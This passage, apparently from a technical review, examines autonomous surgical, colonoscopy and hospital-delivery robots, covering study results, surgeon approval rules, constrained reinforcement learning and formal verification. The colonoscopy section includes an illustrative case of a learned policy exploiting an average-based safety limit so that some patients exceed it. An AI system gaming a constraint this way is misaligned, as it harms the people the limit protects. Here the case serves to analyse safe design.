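SRT-H did only the clipping and cutting. It grasped the neck of the gallbladder once, placed three clips on each tube and made one cut in each. After each clip or cut, it moved the instrument back to a starting position and paused so that a person could load a new clip or change the tool. These return moves account for eight of the 17 tasks.

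SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on all eight gallbladders, none of which it had seen in training. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports an average of six self-corrections per procedure. The high-level policy correctly predicted the next step 97% of the time and whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It chose the right corrective instruction, out of 18 kinds, only 70% of the time. A wrong choice often does little harm, because the policy chooses again three seconds later.

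In a preliminary comparison, the robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were shorter and smoother. The team altered the instruments so that the surgeon and the robot could perform the motions on the same organs without clipping or cutting. The comparison therefore covers movement but not how well clips would hold. Nagy and Haidegger's warning about path length applies here too.

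Axel Krieger, who works on the project at Johns Hopkins, told the *Guardian* that the robot had done "really a full procedure". The paper's phrase, "step-level autonomy", is more accurate. ZME Science places SRT-H at level 4 of the autonomy scale. In Yang and colleagues' version of the scale, a level 4 robot makes medical decisions, but people had made the most important ones before SRT-H started.

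In the training recordings, people dissected each gallbladder until both tubes were clearly visible. They discarded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. The instructions then referred only to a "left tube" and a "right tube", which Hansen and colleagues describe as typically the duct and the artery. Much of the danger in gallbladder surgery comes from the difficulty of telling these two tubes from each other and from nearby structures.

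Eight successes are also weak evidence about safety. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To rule out a failure rate above 1% by the same standard, the team would need about 300 consecutive successes.

Organs from dead animals don't bleed or move with breathing. The team poured red dye over one organ to imitate blood, and the robot performed well even though it had not trained on such images. The cameras on its instruments are still too bulky for the small openings surgeons use in patients. John McGrath, who chairs the robotics steering committee of NHS England, called the results impressive but expected clinical use to be years away.

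### From practice pads to animal tissue

SRT-H had the advantage of training on real pig tissue, with an exact record of how the instruments moved. Such recordings are rare, and practice on plastic models is much cheaper. In *SurgVIL*, another team that includes Krieger (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much robots can learn from this cheaper practice. They trained one set of policies for da Vinci robots to pick up a needle from a suture pad and to cut a clipped tube on a model gallbladder. They then trained a second set on the same practice material plus videos of surgery, from which software had estimated the instruments' movements.

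The team compared three learning systems. ACT had no earlier training, π0 had been trained on general robot tasks, and Gr00t-H on surgical robot data. The table shows the share of 20 trials that succeeded in each setting.

| System and training | Needle, suture pad | Needle, pig tissue | Needle, chicken with fake blood | Cut, model | Cut, normal pig gallbladder | Cut, abnormal pig gallbladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
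| ACT, practice only | 85% | 5% | 5% | 80% | 15% | 15% |
| ACT, with videos | 85% | 50% | 20% | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| π0, practice only | 60% | 10% | 5% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| π0, with videos | 50% | 25% | 5% | 65% | 35% | 20% |
| Gr00t-H, practice only | 95% | 40% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| Gr00t-H, with videos | 85% | 50% | 35% | 70% | 55% | 50% |

Success on practice material is a poor basis for choosing a surgical robot because it does not reliably predict success on tissue. When Chen and colleagues doubled the number of needle demonstrations on the pad, ACT's success there rose to 95%, but it failed all 20 trials on pig tissue.

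Videos helped a great deal, but the best system still failed in 30% of cuts on normal gallbladders and in half of those on abnormal ones, where the duct and artery had swapped sides or had not been fully dissected. Hansen and colleagues left similar cases out of the SRT-H training recordings. SRT-H is a different system with better data, so these figures don't predict how it would do on such organs, but they are a reason to test it on them.

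Policies trained only on practice material sometimes moved to the wrong depth or approached the wrong tube. The experimenters stopped any trial that looked likely to damage tissue and counted it as a failure. That was reasonable in a laboratory, but it means a person was already protecting the tissue in these experiments.

### An appendectomy in live rabbits

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, September 2026) tested a learned policy in living animals. The team attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They then had two robot arms perform the operation on four other rabbits. The arms had to grasp and lift the appendix, bring in a second instrument and cut with electric current.

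The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, taking 15 to 34 seconds under automatic control. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over control of the robot's left arm with its joints in an awkward position. A safety program stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the team finished by hand. All four animals survived the following week.

But in the live animals, the surgeon decided when the robot moved from one phase to the next. The policy uses only the last 0.2 seconds of observations, so it cannot determine how far the operation has progressed and must be given the phase. Yee and colleagues had built a predictor to supply the phase from the endoscope's images, but on a rabbit cadaver it jumped to the final phase, the cut, after a median of 10.6 seconds. The surgeon therefore set the phase by pressing a key. The predictor agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of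 the control steps, which Yee and colleagues attribute to a change in how the endoscope's images looked.

A wrong phase harms performance more than a missing one. In the team's simulator, the chosen policy reached the appendix and closed its jaws on it safely in 81% of runs when given the correct phase, and in 25% when it relied on a predictor trained on the demonstration videos. SRT-H's planner did far better at a similar job, but on organs that people had prepared and positioned as in training.

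The team also had to trade off capability against safety when it chose among 31 designs. It counted a violation whenever an instrument strained too far against the opening in the body wall. One design had a violation in 1 of 16 simulated runs and completed the approach in 7, while the chosen design had violations in 3 runs and completed the approach in 13. The team picked the design with the most completed approaches free of violations, so a violation counted the same as a failure to finish. That rule works for a simulator, but a patient would probably rather have the robot stop than strain against the body wall.

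The choice seems to have done no harm in this case. The difference of two runs could easily be due to chance, and in the live animals the strain never came near the limit while the policy was in control. All the readings above the limit that day occurred while humans were steering the arms, but the comparison is unfair because humans also did the positioning.

Engineers often choose a policy by how closely its predicted movements match new demonstrations, but this measure would have misled the team. As Yee and colleagues retrained more layers of the image-processing network, the match steadily improved while violations rose from 6% to 69% of runs.

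The robot could switch on the cutting current only if five conditions held: the policy's signal passed a threshold, the policy requested the current twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed, and an operator's safety switch permitted it. The first four concern the state of the machine, and only the operator could judge whether the tissue between the jaws was the appendix.

### What surgical patients say they would accept

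In the rabbit study, the surgeon controlled the sequence and the robot handled the instruments. Patients seem to prefer a similar division. Wu, Varnado and colleagues (*Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, 2026) interviewed 50 people at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee who had recently had an operation. They defined "highly willing" as an answer of "quite a bit" or "extremely" on a five-point scale.

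By this definition, 56% were highly willing to have semi-autonomous surgery, but only 14% were if the robot controlled decisions that could cause a disability. If the robot controlled the instruments, 46% were highly willing according to the abstract and 43% according to the results section. The paper does not explain the difference, but 43% is impossible with 50 answers, so perhaps some people skipped the question. Either figure is about three times the 14% for decisions that could cause a disability.

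The remaining 44% includes people who said they were "somewhat willing", so not all of them refused. Patients were answering about a hypothetical operation and might change their minds about a real one. Only 9.7% of those invited took part, at a single hospital, so the sample may overrepresent people interested in the subject. Even a random sample of 50 would narrow the true share only to between about 42% and 69%.

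The interview may have made patients sound more willing than they were. Staff began by describing several benefits of semi-autonomous robots, and patients later named some of the same benefits as reasons for their willingness. The interviewers also avoided the term "AI" to keep attention on the robot. A few patients believed the robot would make surgery faster and so reduce time under anaesthetic, but SRT-H was slower than the surgeon.

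All the patients expected the surgeon to be in the room, and nearly all wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over every part of the operation, including the instruments. One woman worried that a glitch might happen too late for the surgeon to correct. Others feared that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to finish an operation by hand. Wu and colleagues think this fear has a basis and cite a 2025 study in which endoscopists who had used AI became worse at finding bowel growths without it.

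For informed consent, 98% wanted to know how the robot would be used, 88% the risk of unexpected complications, and 74% how the surgeon would deal with a system failure. Many said they did not want to be among the first people the robot operated on. This concern is similar to the warning about unknown risks that the German court required for ROBODOC.

The split between instruments and disabling decisions is hard to apply because a single movement can involve both. When SRT-H closes its scissors, it is controlling an instrument, but if the scissors are around the main bile duct instead of the cystic duct, that movement can injure the patient for life. A hospital that wanted to respect these preferences would have to identify the movements that involve such a decision and give them back to the surgeon.

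### Approving one cut

Just before SRT-H cuts the first tube, three clips are in place, an assistant has fitted the scissors, and the next instruction is to cut the left tube. At this point, the hospital could let the robot continue while a surgeon watches or make it wait for the surgeon's approval.

To illustrate how much time approval adds, suppose that a surgeon needs 300 seconds to do the clipping and cutting by hand, and that each approval takes five seconds. Both figures are invented. At 41% slower, the robot would need 423 seconds.

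| Surgeon approves | Approvals | Total time | Slower than by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 423 s | 41% |
| Both cuts | 2 | 433 s | 44% |
| All clips and cuts | 8 | 463 s | 54% |
| Every task | 17 | 508 s | 69% |

Even if the surgeon approved every task, this would add less than a minute and a half. Some approvals could add no time, because the robot already waits while an assistant loads clips and changes tools, and the surgeon could check the next step then.

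The larger drawback is that a surgeon watching one robot spends at least 423 seconds on a task that would take 300 by hand, although the work may be less tiring. Hansen and colleagues cite a forecast that the United States will be short of about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030, and a robot can ease the shortage only if the surgeon does something else while it works. A surgeon who supervised two robots at once would spend about 212 seconds per patient, but could not watch both closely. Saving labour this way therefore conflicts with what the Vanderbilt patients expected.

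A surgeon's approval protects most when the robot cannot undo the action. SRT-H can retry a missed grasp, so approving the grasp protects little, but it cannot repair a cut. The best time for the surgeon to check is when the scissors are around the tube but have not closed. Before the scissors move, the surgeon could check only the instruction. The low-level policy might still carry out a correct instruction on the wrong tube, or the left tube might not be the cystic duct.

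*SurgVIL* describes policies that approached the wrong tube in experiments, and SRT-H once reached for both. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tested SRT-H's policy on individual clipping and cutting tasks, on the real robot and in a simulator trained on recordings, and the two success rates were almost identical. In some simulated failures, the policy grabbed and cut the wrong tube, though this does not prove that the real robot would do the same.

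Such an error may be too rare for a supervisor to be ready for it. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the scissors are about to close on the wrong tube once in 500 cuts. With two cuts per operation, that is once in 250 operations, and the test on eight gallbladders would have had only a 3% chance of revealing it. A surgeon who is asked to approve 500 cuts would be right to approve 499 of them, and may start to do so without looking properly. Nobody knows what share of such errors surgeons would catch with SRT-H. If they caught nine out of ten, one cut in 5,000 would still be wrong. If habit lowered the catch rate to half, it would be one in 1,000, which means five times as many injuries with the same robot and the same rule.

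The robot's ability to correct itself may make supervision harder. A surgeon watching SRT-H sees it repair about six errors per operation without help. Waiting is therefore usually the right response, but it is the wrong one when the robot can't repair an error. The surgeon also has little time to decide, since the low-level policy generates about two seconds of movement at once.

Without required approvals, the surgeon has to notice an error and then interrupt SRT-H by voice or touchscreen. Its developers also plan to add uncertainty estimates so that the robot can warn the surgeon when uncertainty is high. These warnings would direct the surgeon's attention to doubtful cases, but a policy can also be wrong when its estimated uncertainty is low. Surgeons would learn to dismiss the warnings if false alarms were frequent. In the example, the high-level policy makes 141 decisions in 423 seconds.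 At 95% accuracy, about seven of its correction flags would be wrong, so an alarm based on those flags alone would be nearly useless.

*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes a related method in STAR, which blended the surgeon's control with the robot's according to how certain the system was. This avoids stopping at every step, but the surgeon has to know at each moment who is in control.

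A more cautious approach is to automate camera control first. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, considers this a natural starting point because it relieves the surgeon of a routine burden without replacing surgical judgement. If the camera points the wrong way, the error cuts no tissue and the surgeon notices it at once.

For the current SRT-H, requiring the surgeon to approve the two cuts seems to be the best rule. It takes about ten seconds in the example and covers the irreversible action. The surgeon is also less likely to approve requests by reflex when there are two rather than 17. However, catching a misplaced clip would still depend on ordinary supervision, and the rule would not save the surgeon any time.

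### Proposals for oversight and the replies

In May 2026, surgeons and researchers at King's College London published a broader proposal, *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), in *Frontiers in Science*. They expect robots to take on more of each operation, including some surgical actions and responses to emergencies. Surgeons would supervise, coordinate and make the high-level decisions. Scrub nurses, who now hand over instruments, would supervise assistive robots, and circulating nurses would coordinate the robots that bring supplies.

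The journal's press release, *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery*, sets out the main proposals. Surgeons should remain the "chief decision-makers", and software should present its findings differently to each member of the team so that the chain of authority stays clear. Clinical trials should use standard measures for the software and for how people and robots work together. Regulators should work with professional bodies to oversee training. They should also change how they license and monitor systems that keep learning after approval, because these systems may come to behave differently from the versions they tested.

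Standard measures for teamwork would fill a gap, since a trial could then report how often supervisors catch a wrong cut as well as how often the robot makes one. The principle that the surgeon is the chief decision-maker is less helpful on its own, because it covers both a surgeon who approves every cut and one who presses "start" and watches two robots from the next room. These arrangements differ greatly in cost and in risk to the patient.

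In his published reply, Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University comes closer to a working rule by proposing that the surgeon and the robot share an up-to-date picture of the situation and that the surgeon's intentions be clear to the robot. He also proposes models of each patient's anatomy that keep the robot within protective boundaries. These boundaries still work when the surgeon's attention drifts, but they depend on the model being right. If the model labels the main bile duct as the cystic duct, the boundary will allow the wrong cut.

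The journal has also announced a reply by Michail Koutentakis and colleagues of the Robotic Global Surgical Society, who call for countries to coordinate governance so that rules on accountability and fairness keep up with practice.

Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi, of the American hospital group Northwell Health, expect AI to make surgery more uniform and improve its results, but they want safeguards so that surgeons can still innovate and develop the judgement they need to oversee autonomous systems. Surgeons now acquire that judgement largely by operating. If robots take over routine gallbladder removals, trainees will have fewer chances to learn what a misplaced clip looks like or how to finish an operation by hand. Better approval rules cannot solve this problem. To keep competent supervisors, hospitals may have to leave some operations to trainees even when a robot could do them, and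 give up part of the labour saving.

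## Robotic colonoscopy: speed against pressure on the bowel wall

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the anus and along the large bowel to its far end, the caecum, looking for cancer and growths that may turn into it. The tube can press too hard on the bowel wall anywhere along the way, so there is no single dangerous moment for the doctor to approve beforehand. In gallbladder surgery there is, because the most dangerous action is a cut.

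Pressure on the bowel wall hurts because pain receptors in the gut are especially sensitive to stretching, according to *Magnetic Flexible Endoscope*, a Vanderbilt University page about a robot the university is helping to develop. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) identifies looping as the most frequent cause of pain. Looping happens when the doctor feeds in more tube but the tip stops advancing, so the extra length bows out against the wall. Looping also raises the risk of perforation, a hole in the bowel.

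A robot that reaches the caecum quickly lets a hospital examine more patients in a day. But a robot built to make progress will tend to keep pushing at a bend, when backing off and trying another angle would be gentler but slower. Many navigation programs make this worse by steering towards the darkest part of the image, which is usually the deepest. At a sharp bend, that leads the tip into the inner wall.

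Patients also benefit from a quick examination and from a complete one, since an unfinished examination can miss a cancer. Sometimes a better technique makes the procedure both faster and less painful. EMJ's *Water Exchange Improves Unsedated Colonoscopy Outcomes* reports a randomised trial of 200 unsedated patients in Wuhan, all examined with a cap on the tip of the scope. Adding water exchange in the lower colon cut the median time to reach the caecum from seven minutes to five, and patients reported less pain in the left colon.

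### Training a robot under a safety limit

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy to collect more reward on average.

A designer could discourage pushing by subtracting a penalty for each contact with the wall. That is a weighted sum, and the designer has to guess the weight. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety separate. Each attempt produces a total reward and a total cost, such as the number of wall contacts, and training searches for the policy π that will

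maximise *J*ᵣ(π) subject to *J*꜀(π) ≤ *d*,

where *J*ᵣ is the expected reward, *J*꜀ the expected cost and *d* the limit.

The usual method introduces a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as a price on each unit of cost. The program maximises *J*ᵣ − λ(*J*꜀ − *d*) and updates the price after each round of training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(*J*꜀ − *d*)).

The step size η controls how fast the penalty weight changes. While the robot exceeds the limit, *J*꜀ − *d* is positive and the weight rises. Once the robot is under the limit, the weight falls and the robot can pursue more reward. The weight can't go below zero, because a negative weight would reward the robot for hitting the wall.

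Suppose the limit is 50 contacts per examination and η is 0.3. Suppose also that the robot makes 90 contacts when there is no penalty for them (λ = 0), and five fewer for each one-point increase in λ.

| Round | λ | Average contacts | Above or below the limit | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90 | +40 | +12 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | −20 | −6 |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | +10 | +3 |
| 4 | 9 | 45 | −5 | −1.5 |
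| 5 | 7.5 | 52.5 | +2.5 | +0.75 |

The penalty settles at 8, where the robot makes exactly 50 contacts. A fixed penalty of 8 would have had the same effect, but the designer could not have known that number in advance.

### The 2023 simulator study

Corsi and colleagues tried this method on a simulated capsule, 36 mm long, with a camera at the front. The capsule travelled through four colon models based on CT scans, with walls that deformed under pressure. The policy received the camera image as a grid of 16 brightness values. It could steer the capsule up, down, left or right, or keep it straight, always at 3 mm per second.

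The robot received ten points for reaching the end of the colon and small penalties for touching the wall and for the distance still to go. The standard version learned from this reward alone. The constrained version also had a limit of 500 time steps in contact with the wall per attempt, and one long collision could use up much of it.

Both versions reached the end of all four colons in every trial. The constrained version's average cost was below the limit after about 300 training attempts, while the standard version's stayed above it. Relative to the colon's centre line, the constrained version's path was shorter than the standard version's in three models (0.84 against 0.91 in one of them) and slightly longer in the simplest. These path figures come from a single constrained policy that also passed the later safety checks, so a typical policy may do worse.

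The study did not test whether the robot would have to slow down to be gentler on the bowel wall. The robot's speed was fixed, so it could avoid the wall only by steering better. The measure of wall contact also ignored force, so a light graze and a hard push counted the same if they lasted equally long.

Corsi and colleagues write that preventing perforation takes precedence over reaching the end of the colon, yet they chose a limit of 500 that improved safety without compromising the reward. A limit chosen that way is unlikely to reduce the robot's efficiency much, whatever the patient would have wanted.

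### Single violations and formal verification

A limit on the expected cost restricts only the average across examinations. If nine examinations involve 100 time steps of contact each and the tenth involves 4,000, the average is 490, so the robot meets a limit of 500 even though the tenth patient may have a perforated bowel.

A robot can even learn to exploit a limit on average discomfort. In the earlier example of a robot that lifts patients, a strict discomfort limit of 2.5 led to the eight-minute plan. If the limit applied only to the average, the robot could alternate between the six-minute plan, with a discomfort of 3, and the nine-minute plan, with a discomfort of 2. The average time would fall to 7.5 minutes and the average discomfort would be exactly 2.5, but half the patients would have more discomfort than the limit allows.

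Corsi and colleagues therefore added formal verification, which uses mathematics to check a trained network against a rule for every input in a defined set. They wrote four equivalent rules, one for each edge of the brightness grid. For example, the robot must not steer up if the top row is very bright (0.8 to 1) and the remaining squares are darker (0 to 0.6), because a bright area usually means a nearby wall is reflecting the lamp. A program called VeriNet then searched for any image that met a rule's brightness conditions but made the policy steer toward the bright edge. If no such image exists, the policy obeys that rule for the whole set.

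The researchers trained 5,000 policies from different random starting points, picked the best by success and lack of collisions, and verified 300 for each method. The table shows how many policies broke each rule for at least one possible image.

| Rule | Standard, of 300 | Constrained, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't steer up into a bright area | 300 | 221 |
| Don't steer down into a bright area | 246 | 198 |
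| Don't steer left into a bright area | 80 | 53 |
| Don't steer right into a bright area | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that obeyed all four rules | 0 | 3 |

The constraint helped, but 99% of the constrained policies still failed. A policy fails if any image can make it steer into the wall, however rare that image is, so these figures don't measure how often a robot would do so during an examination. They do show that a perfect success rate is weak evidence of safety. One standard policy acted safely on one image and dangerously on another that differed by 0.18 in a single square. Ordinary testing could easily miss such a failure. Corsi and colleagues suspect that every standard policy broke the first rule because bright upper edges were rare in training. They would also be rare in tests run on the same simulator.

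The proof covers only what the rules describe. None of the four rules applies if one square has a brightness of 0.7, or if the whole image is bright, as it may be when the camera faces the wall directly. Going straight ahead is always allowed, and the robot has no action for stopping or backing up. Fluid or a polyp could also change the brightness even if the distance to the wall stayed the same. Corsi and colleagues planned to test such conditions and a real robot later. A hospital could trust what the proof shows about the network, but it would need other evidence that the rules protect the bowel.

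### Newer results in tissue and patients

In *ColoACT*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that policies trained in simulation transfer poorly to real tissue because simulators can't faithfully reproduce how a soft, sticky bowel responds to contact. They trained their policy by imitation, as the SRT-H team did, using 214 recordings of people driving a small treaded robot through colons removed from pigs.

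On four new pig colons, the robot got through 85.4% of 48 straight sections and 72.5% of 40 curved ones. It managed 70% of right-angle turns. This is good for a first attempt but far from a complete examination. The chance of a failure grows with each section, as it does with each of SRT-H's 17 tasks. At 72.5% per curve, the robot would get through four in a row 28% of the time.

The robot steered much more smoothly than one with a simpler imitation policy, partly because each command averages up to 16 overlapping predictions. Smooth steering should be gentler on the bowel. But the system runs 15 times a second, so in steady operation half of the predictions in each average are more than half a second old. This could delay the robot's response to a sudden contact, so smoothness is a poor substitute for measuring force.

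Ahmed, Borvorntanajanya and colleagues (2025) measured force in *Reducing applied force in colonoscopy using a novel soft robotic colonoscope*. Nine endoscopists steered a standard scope and a soft robot that advances by growing from its tip, both in a model of part of the left colon.

| Measure | Standard scope | Soft robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average force, rectum | 2.82 N | 0.25 N |
| Average force, sigmoid colon | 1.45 N | 0.19 N |
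| Highest force, rectum | 19.03 N | 1.31 N |
| Average time | 32 seconds | 59 seconds |

The peak force of 19 newtons is roughly the weight of a two-kilogram bag pressing on the bowel wall. The robot reduced that peak by more than 90% but took nearly twice as long, a trade-off the 2023 simulation left out because it used a fixed speed. The trade-off may shrink with practice, since the endoscopists got faster over a few runs. They complained that they could no longer feel resistance through the tube, which is how they normally notice a loop.

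The largest recent patient study with detailed figures on discomfort is Ahmed, Coda and colleagues (2025), *A UK single‐center pilot experience using a novel robotic inchworm colonoscopy system*. One experienced endoscopist examined 93 patients with Endotics, a disposable robot that crawls by gripping the bowel, stretching and contracting. The endoscopist steered it with a hand-held controller. Only one patient had sedation, though some breathed nitrous oxide.

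The robot reached the caecum in 74 patients (80%), compared with 95.1% in England's bowel screening programme. It took 41 minutes on average to get there and 76 minutes for the whole procedure. In the Wuhan patients, reaching the caecum took five to seven minutes, but Ahmed and colleagues deliberately recruited people whose examinations were likely to be difficult. Twenty-one had already had a failed standard colonoscopy, and the robot completed the examination in 14 of them. For those patients, a slow robotic examination may be much more efficient than another failed standard colonoscopy.

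A slow robot also leaves fewer appointments for other patients because each examination takes longer. However, the staff used an ordinary clinic room, which frees the endoscopy unit for other work. The study doesn't compare the two effects.

The American company Neptune Medical (2026) reports better completion with its Triton robot. All 50 patients in a Polish trial had a complete examination, with no adverse events over 14 days. Like SRT-H's eight successes, this is limited evidence of safety, because a trial of 50 can't rule out harm to one patient in 20, and perforation in ordinary colonoscopy is much rarer than that. The company's key findings cover detection rates and the operator's workload, but not patients' pain, the force on the bowel or the time taken. Neptune Medical announced in 2026 that American regulators had since cleared the robot for use throughout the colon.

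A magnetic robot pulls the scope from the front, so nobody has to push a stiff tube. A robotic arm moves a magnet outside the body, and a second magnet in the scope's tip follows it. Keith Obstein, who led the first trial at Vanderbilt, told Discoveries in Medicine that all five patients were awake, tolerated the procedure "remarkably well" and had no adverse events. The registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2023) gives reason for caution because every patient had a standard colonoscopy first. The trial also excluded people with a previous failed colonoscopy or severe diverticulosis (many pouches in the bowel wall), who are some of the patients who might most need a gentler robot.

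Robots seem to make the work easier for the operator. Neptune Medical reports a workload 67% lower than in manual colonoscopy on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about effort and frustration. In an earlier laboratory test of the magnetic robot with ten non-experts, EMJ reports that 58% of attempts reached the target within 20 minutes under direct control, 96% with assisted steering and 100% with semi-autonomous navigation. The Robot Report adds that participants found the scope easier to operate with this assistance. Patients could benefit too, since a tired or frustrated operator may well be rougher, but the workload score doesn't measure the effect on patients.

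The review *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* is rightly cautious. Because much of the evidence comes from engineering tests and small early series, the review treats most of it as showing that the robots can work, but does not consider their clinical effectiveness established.

### Pain that the robot does not measure

None of these robots takes the patient's reports of pain as input during the procedure. In the Endotics study, staff collected patients' discomfort scores afterwards, and the Vanderbilt team also waited until after the procedure to interview its five patients. Diagnostics World News (2020) described a planned trial of the magnetic robot in Leeds that would ask 17 unsedated volunteers about discomfort in real time. But the researchers wanted these answers as a trial result and did not propose to connect them to the robot's controls.

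For now, the patient has to report pain to the endoscopist, who can slow down or stop. In the Endotics study, ten patients withdrew consent because of pain. The endoscopist recorded severe discomfort in six of the 93 patients, so at least four people stopped the examination because of pain that the endoscopist had rated as moderate or less. An observer's rating is a weak substitute for the patient's own.

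The study's average discomfort score is just as misleading for an individual. Fourteen patients whose standard colonoscopy had failed because of pain gave it a mean score of 4.71 out of 5, and gave the robot 1.71. Eleven of them gave the robot a 1, but two gave it a 4 and one a 5. Some of the drop in the mean score would probably have occurred with any second examination, because the researchers had selected people whose first one went very badly.

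A fixed force limit cannot account for this variation. Suppose a robot may never press harder than 2 newtons. One patient, with scar tissue from an old operation, has severe pain at 1 newton, so the limit allows the robot to hurt her for the whole examination. Another feels nothing at 4 newtons, and for him the limit may only make the procedure longer or stop the robot from passing a tight bend. A sensor at the tip would also miss a loop in the instrument pressing on the wall further back. The limit also doesn't account for the preferences of a third patient, who would choose ten painful minutes over forty uncomfortable ones.

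Constrained training doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the penalty weight λ changes only during training, so the balance between progress and contact is fixed before the robot enters a patient. Engineers could train several policies under different limits and give the patient a button that switches to a gentler one, or the button could reduce the robot's speed directly.

The button should not replace the force limit, however. Pain can come too late to prevent an injury, and a patient who feels little pain can still have a fragile bowel. A better design would have a force limit to prevent perforation, which the patient could not raise, and a lower limit for comfort, which the patient could change during the examination. Only patients who are awake could make that change. Vanderbilt University's page describes deep anaesthesia as the norm in the United States, and under it the doctor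 has to set both limits.

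## Service robots in hospital corridors and care homes

People who meet a delivery robot in a corridor usually haven't agreed to the encounter, whereas a patient can refuse a robotic colonoscopy and, if awake, ask the doctor to slow down. The people in the corridor include hurried nurses, visitors, and patients with walking frames. If the robot takes the shortest route at a steady speed, they have to step aside or wait, and delivery times don't measure that inconvenience.

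### The same robot on different wards

Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in Organizations*, did ethnographic fieldwork at a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. Staff on the post-partum wards made the robot part of their routine and of the ward's social life, while staff on the medical wards resisted it because it disrupted their work.

Mutlu and Forlizzi attributed the difference to patients' needs, which shaped the staff's work, goals and use of the corridors. Staff on the medical wards had little tolerance for interruptions and thought the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Heavy traffic and clutter in the robot's path also caused breakdowns.

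How much a delivery robot disrupts a nurse's work depends on what the nurse is doing when it arrives, so a delivery that helps on one ward can get in the way on another. A hospital-wide average delivery time would hide most of this variation. A robot could avoid some of these interruptions if it could detect when the people nearby were busy with something urgent.

### Estimating how ill a patient is

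*Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department* (Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2021) describes SafeDQN, a program that tries to route robots away from the most severely ill patients. Emergency departments sometimes treat patients in the corridor when the rooms are full, so a robot bringing supplies may drive past someone who is having a heart attack.

SafeDQN estimates severity from video. It relies on two rules of thumb that the researchers took from the medical literature and from years of work with emergency staff: severely ill patients have more staff around them, and those staff move faster. The score is

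severity = *v* × *P* / (1 + *T*),

where *v* is the average amount of movement in the video, *P* the largest number of people visible at once, and *T* the number of patients in the department.

Suppose six people surround a patient, their movement measures 0.5, and the department has nine patients. The patient's score is 0.5 × 6 / (9 + 1) = 0.3. Another patient, surrounded by two calmer staff whose movement measures 0.2, scores 0.04. If the department fills up to 19 patients, both scores halve. The order stays the same, but a fixed cut-off for "severely ill" would classify fewer patients that way. Taylor and colleagues say that each department would have to tune the cut-off, and that one with many severe cases might need a higher one so that the robot can still find a path. Whether a patient counts as severely ill would then depend partly on the robot's need to make deliveries.

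The program learns its routes by reinforcement learning on a map divided into squares. Its designers chose the rewards.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +1 |
| Ordinary move | −0.04 |
| Passing a less ill patient | −0.15 |
| Passing a severely ill patient | −0.30 |
| Returning to a square | −0.25 |
| Entering the area of patient rooms | −0.75 |

In this invented example, the robot can take three routes to a nurse who needs supplies. The totals omit the discount that such programs apply to later rewards.

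| Route | Moves | Severely ill patients passed | Less ill patients passed | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the main corridor | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Past the waiting area | 10 | 0 | 1 | **0.53** |
| Around the outside | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |

A planner that considers only length ranks the first two routes equally and may send the robot past two resuscitations. SafeDQN takes the route past the waiting area, which avoids both resuscitations without adding distance. When two routes are equally long, efficiency and ethical alignment don't conflict, and the robot only needs the information to tell them apart.

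The outside route involves a trade-off between distance and avoiding patients, and the reward values determine how far the robot will detour. The penalty for passing a severely ill patient is 0.26 larger than the penalty for an ordinary move, a difference equal to six and a half ordinary moves. The robot will therefore make a detour of six extra moves to avoid one such patient, but not a detour of eight. For a less ill patient, the limit is two extra moves. The paper gives no medical reason for the relative sizes of these penalties.

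### What SafeDQN achieved in simulation

Taylor and colleagues compared SafeDQN with A* and Dijkstra's algorithm, two standard methods of finding the shortest path. They used four simulated maps and two ways of measuring movement in the videos, and the table gives the average across all eight set-ups.

| Method | Path length | Severely ill patients disturbed per run | Less ill patients disturbed per run |
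|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 11.5 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Dijkstra | 11.4 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| SafeDQN | 11.4 | 0.06 | 0.75 |

SafeDQN disturbed fewer severely ill patients but more of the other patients, as expected from its rewards. Most of the reduction came from one set-up, in which it disturbed 0.3 severely ill patients per run, compared with 1.0 for A* and 1.5 for Dijkstra's algorithm. In most of the other set-ups, the shortest path rarely led past a severely ill patient anyway.

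Taylor and colleagues also describe SafeDQN's paths as the quickest, which is harder to accept. In one set-up, its average path was 17.2 squares long, against 11.2 for A* and 12.0 for Dijkstra's algorithm, and it disturbed at least as many severely ill patients. In several others, its paths were shorter than those of the other two algorithms. A correct version of either algorithm finds the shortest path, so SafeDQN should not be able to beat them on identical journeys. The journeys probably differed between methods, so small differences in length mean little.

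### Where the severity estimate could fail

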